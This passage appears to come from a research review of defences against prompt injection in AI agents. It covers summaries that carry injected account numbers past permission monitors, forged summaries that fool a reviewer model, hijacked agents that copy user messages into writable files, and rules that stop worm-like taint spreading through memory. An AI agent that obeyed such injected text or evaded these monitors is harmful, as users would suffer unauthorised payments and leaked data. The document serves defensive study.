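To confirm that the summary's position mattered, Fei and colleagues moved the same summaries between the user's message and the result of a tool call. Progent named the attacker's account in its new permissions in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was the user's message, but never when it was a tool result. In a larger comparison, in which a small model wrote the summaries, 31 of 100 post-compaction attacks succeeded with Progent and 33 without it, so compaction had removed almost all of Progent's protection.

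Stronger models write safer summaries, but only in some cases. Two newer models flagged the account number as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it from an injected instruction, and Progent then rarely permitted a payment to that account. But the models seldom flagged an account number that appeared as plain information.

Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but contains no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed that payment.

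### Why a better summary cannot solve the problem

Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any system that has only the text to go by and no record of who wrote which part. Suppose such a system accepts the account number in a genuine notice with probability p, and the one in a forged notice with probability q. Then

p − q ≤ d

where d measures how well anyone could tell the two situations apart from the text. It is 0 if genuine and forged notices follow exactly the same pattern, and 1 if they never look alike.

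This is true because the probability that the system accepts the account number depends only on the text. The average probability for genuine notices can therefore differ from the average for forged ones only to the extent that the two collections of texts differ, and by at most d.

If d is 0.1, for example, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forgeries. A more careful summary or a more capable model cannot lower that minimum. Injected instructions are easier to catch because genuine notices rarely contain commands addressed to an AI agent, so d is larger.

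Fei and colleagues' design solves this by giving the monitor only the user's own messages, word for word, while the agent still reads the summary. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, using a key that the agent cannot reach. It also tags the ordered list of messages and counts them. The monitor can then detect a forged message, a replayed message, or a missing one, such as a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

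Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked AgentDojo cases through different arrangements:

| What the monitor reads | What the agent reads | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as the user's message | 7 | 9 |
| The user's own messages | The summary, as the user's message | 0 | 13 |
| The user's own messages | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
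| The user's own messages | Only the user's own messages | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, with no compaction | The whole conversation | 2 | 27 |

The single attack in the fourth row had also succeeded without compaction. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026. Codex uses a second model as a reviewer to check risky calls against what the user has authorised, and this reviewer now treats summaries as the agent's words instead of the user's. Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary so that it claimed the user wanted a payment to the attacker. The old reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new one approved none. Fei and colleagues also wrote a filter on the same principle, which worked well inside one running program. It failed when the conversation passed through a file that the agent could write to, because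 a hijacked agent could copy old user messages into the file, which the cryptographic tags prevent.

Neither method helps if the user writes "pay whatever account the notice gives". That instruction lets the contents of the notice determine which account is paid, so the limit p − q ≤ d applies again unless the system can verify who sent the notice.

### Keeping tainted text away from restored tools

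Memory systems could apply the same principle by recording where each note came from. Dash and colleagues recommend this so that the software can hold back notes from untrusted sources when it loads memory. The system must also keep this record when it rewrites a note, so a summary of a stranger's email must still be labeled as coming from the stranger.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, turn this into a set of rules for agents that keep notes and settings in files. They describe the danger as a sequence: the agent saves tainted text to a file, the file later enters a model's context, and the model then does something risky. Each event may be permitted by itself, so a system that checks them one at a time would miss the pattern. Their defence breaks the sequence in four places:

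| Kind of text | Rule |
|---|---|
| Settings that define the agent's identity and limits | The agent can never change them while it runs |
| Ordinary files that contain tainted text | They cannot enter the context while the session holds high-risk tools |
| Long-term memory | New notes wait in a separate store until they pass a fixed check |
| New text from outside, such as email | The agent may read it but then loses its high-risk tools |

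The first rule would have prevented the Copilot attack. Under the second, a session must give up its tools before it can read a tainted file. For example, if Monday's session saves notes from a hostile newsletter, Tuesday's session can load them only after giving up the ability to make payments. SLIM likewise refused some risky reads. Ordinary programs may still process the file and report a limited result, such as an error code, because the file's text does not reach the model.

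The check on a memory note covers its format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. A note such as "preferred language: French" might pass. Free text about what the agent should do in future fails, as does anything that grants a permission. The model can propose a note but cannot approve it.

Under the last rule, which resembles a fence, the agent can regain its tools only through a reset of its context or a check from outside the model, such as code that extracts a single value in a fixed format, a digital signature or review by a person. The model's own judgement that a text is harmless does not count as such a check.

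Zha and Wang prove that tainted text cannot complete the sequence if the monitor sees every read and every risky action, and if the labels follow the text wherever it goes. The second condition is hard to meet, because the system has to label everything the model writes after it has read something untrusted. In tests on one agent framework, the rules stopped all the attacks that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued normally but give no completion rates, so it is unclear how much the rules interfere with that work. The outside check can also let through a false account number from an approved source.

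Records of permissions also need protection from summarising. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may export some data because its manager authorised it. If the organisation then withdraws the manager's authority, the agent must stop unless the organisation had also authorised it directly. Before the withdrawal, the agent has the same permissions with or without that direct authorisation, so a note that lists only current permissions is not enough to determine whether the agent must stop.

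Choi and colleagues tested four models on 16 pairs of such cases. With a short extract from the history, the models judged both cases correctly in at most 2 pairs. When a trusted record outside the model supplied the decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. In a related test with GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two cases in a pair were identical, so the errors there came from missing information rather than the model's reasoning. This supports keeping approvals in a complete record that the monitor consults, rather than relying on what remains in the agent's context or memory.

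### The cost of asking again and of forgetting

An agent could ask every time instead of storing approvals, but people who see many prompts stop reading them. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions* cites an Anthropic figure that developers approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The guide adds that they do so without careful review, but the figure alone can't establish that. Most requests are legitimate, and if only one prompt in a thousand were hostile, a perfectly careful developer would still approve 99.9% of them. It is also hard to stay careful when nearly every check turns out to have been unnecessary.

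Tired users also change the meaning of Zhang and colleagues' results, which assume that nobody approves a hostile action. Suppose instead that a user approves 93% of all prompts whatever they contain. With no stored approvals, GPT-4.1 attempted the attacker's action at a rate of 0.368. If executed actions achieved the attacker's goal as often as they did after 64 tasks, the success rate would be

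0.368 × 0.93 × 0.687 = 23.5%

Stored approvals for whole tools would then add only about four points, to reach 27.9%. Real users presumably notice some hostile requests, so the true difference should lie between 4 and 28 points. Storing a narrow approval for a routine command may even help, if users who see fewer prompts look more carefully at the unusual ones, but none of these studies tested that.

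GitHub still considers confirmation prompts necessary. Its *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that a hijacked chat can expose confidential files or run code without the user's consent. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted in The Stack, expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations but says that for now people have to monitor what the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant to the attacks in those tests but could still be tricked reliably.

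Permissions that never change can also keep an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. In Fei and colleagues' tests without any attack, an agent whose permissions stayed fixed after the first request completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent derived new permissions for each request, the agent completed it in 41. PORTICO left some tasks unfinished for a similar reason.

An agent can sometimes forget text and still complete almost as many tasks. In the 40 cases with compaction, the agent completed 27 tasks when it saw the whole conversation, 26 when it saw only the user's own messages, and fewer with any summary. But these tasks were short, and the agent could reread the bank records or emails when it needed them. An assistant that has learned a user's preferences over several months may have no document to go back to.

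Agents that run on a schedule have the least opportunity to ask the user for approval again. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an agent works when no user is present and so depends on stored permissions. If the bill-paying assistant runs at night, its owner can limit it to known suppliers and modest amounts, but any payment outside those limits has to wait until morning.
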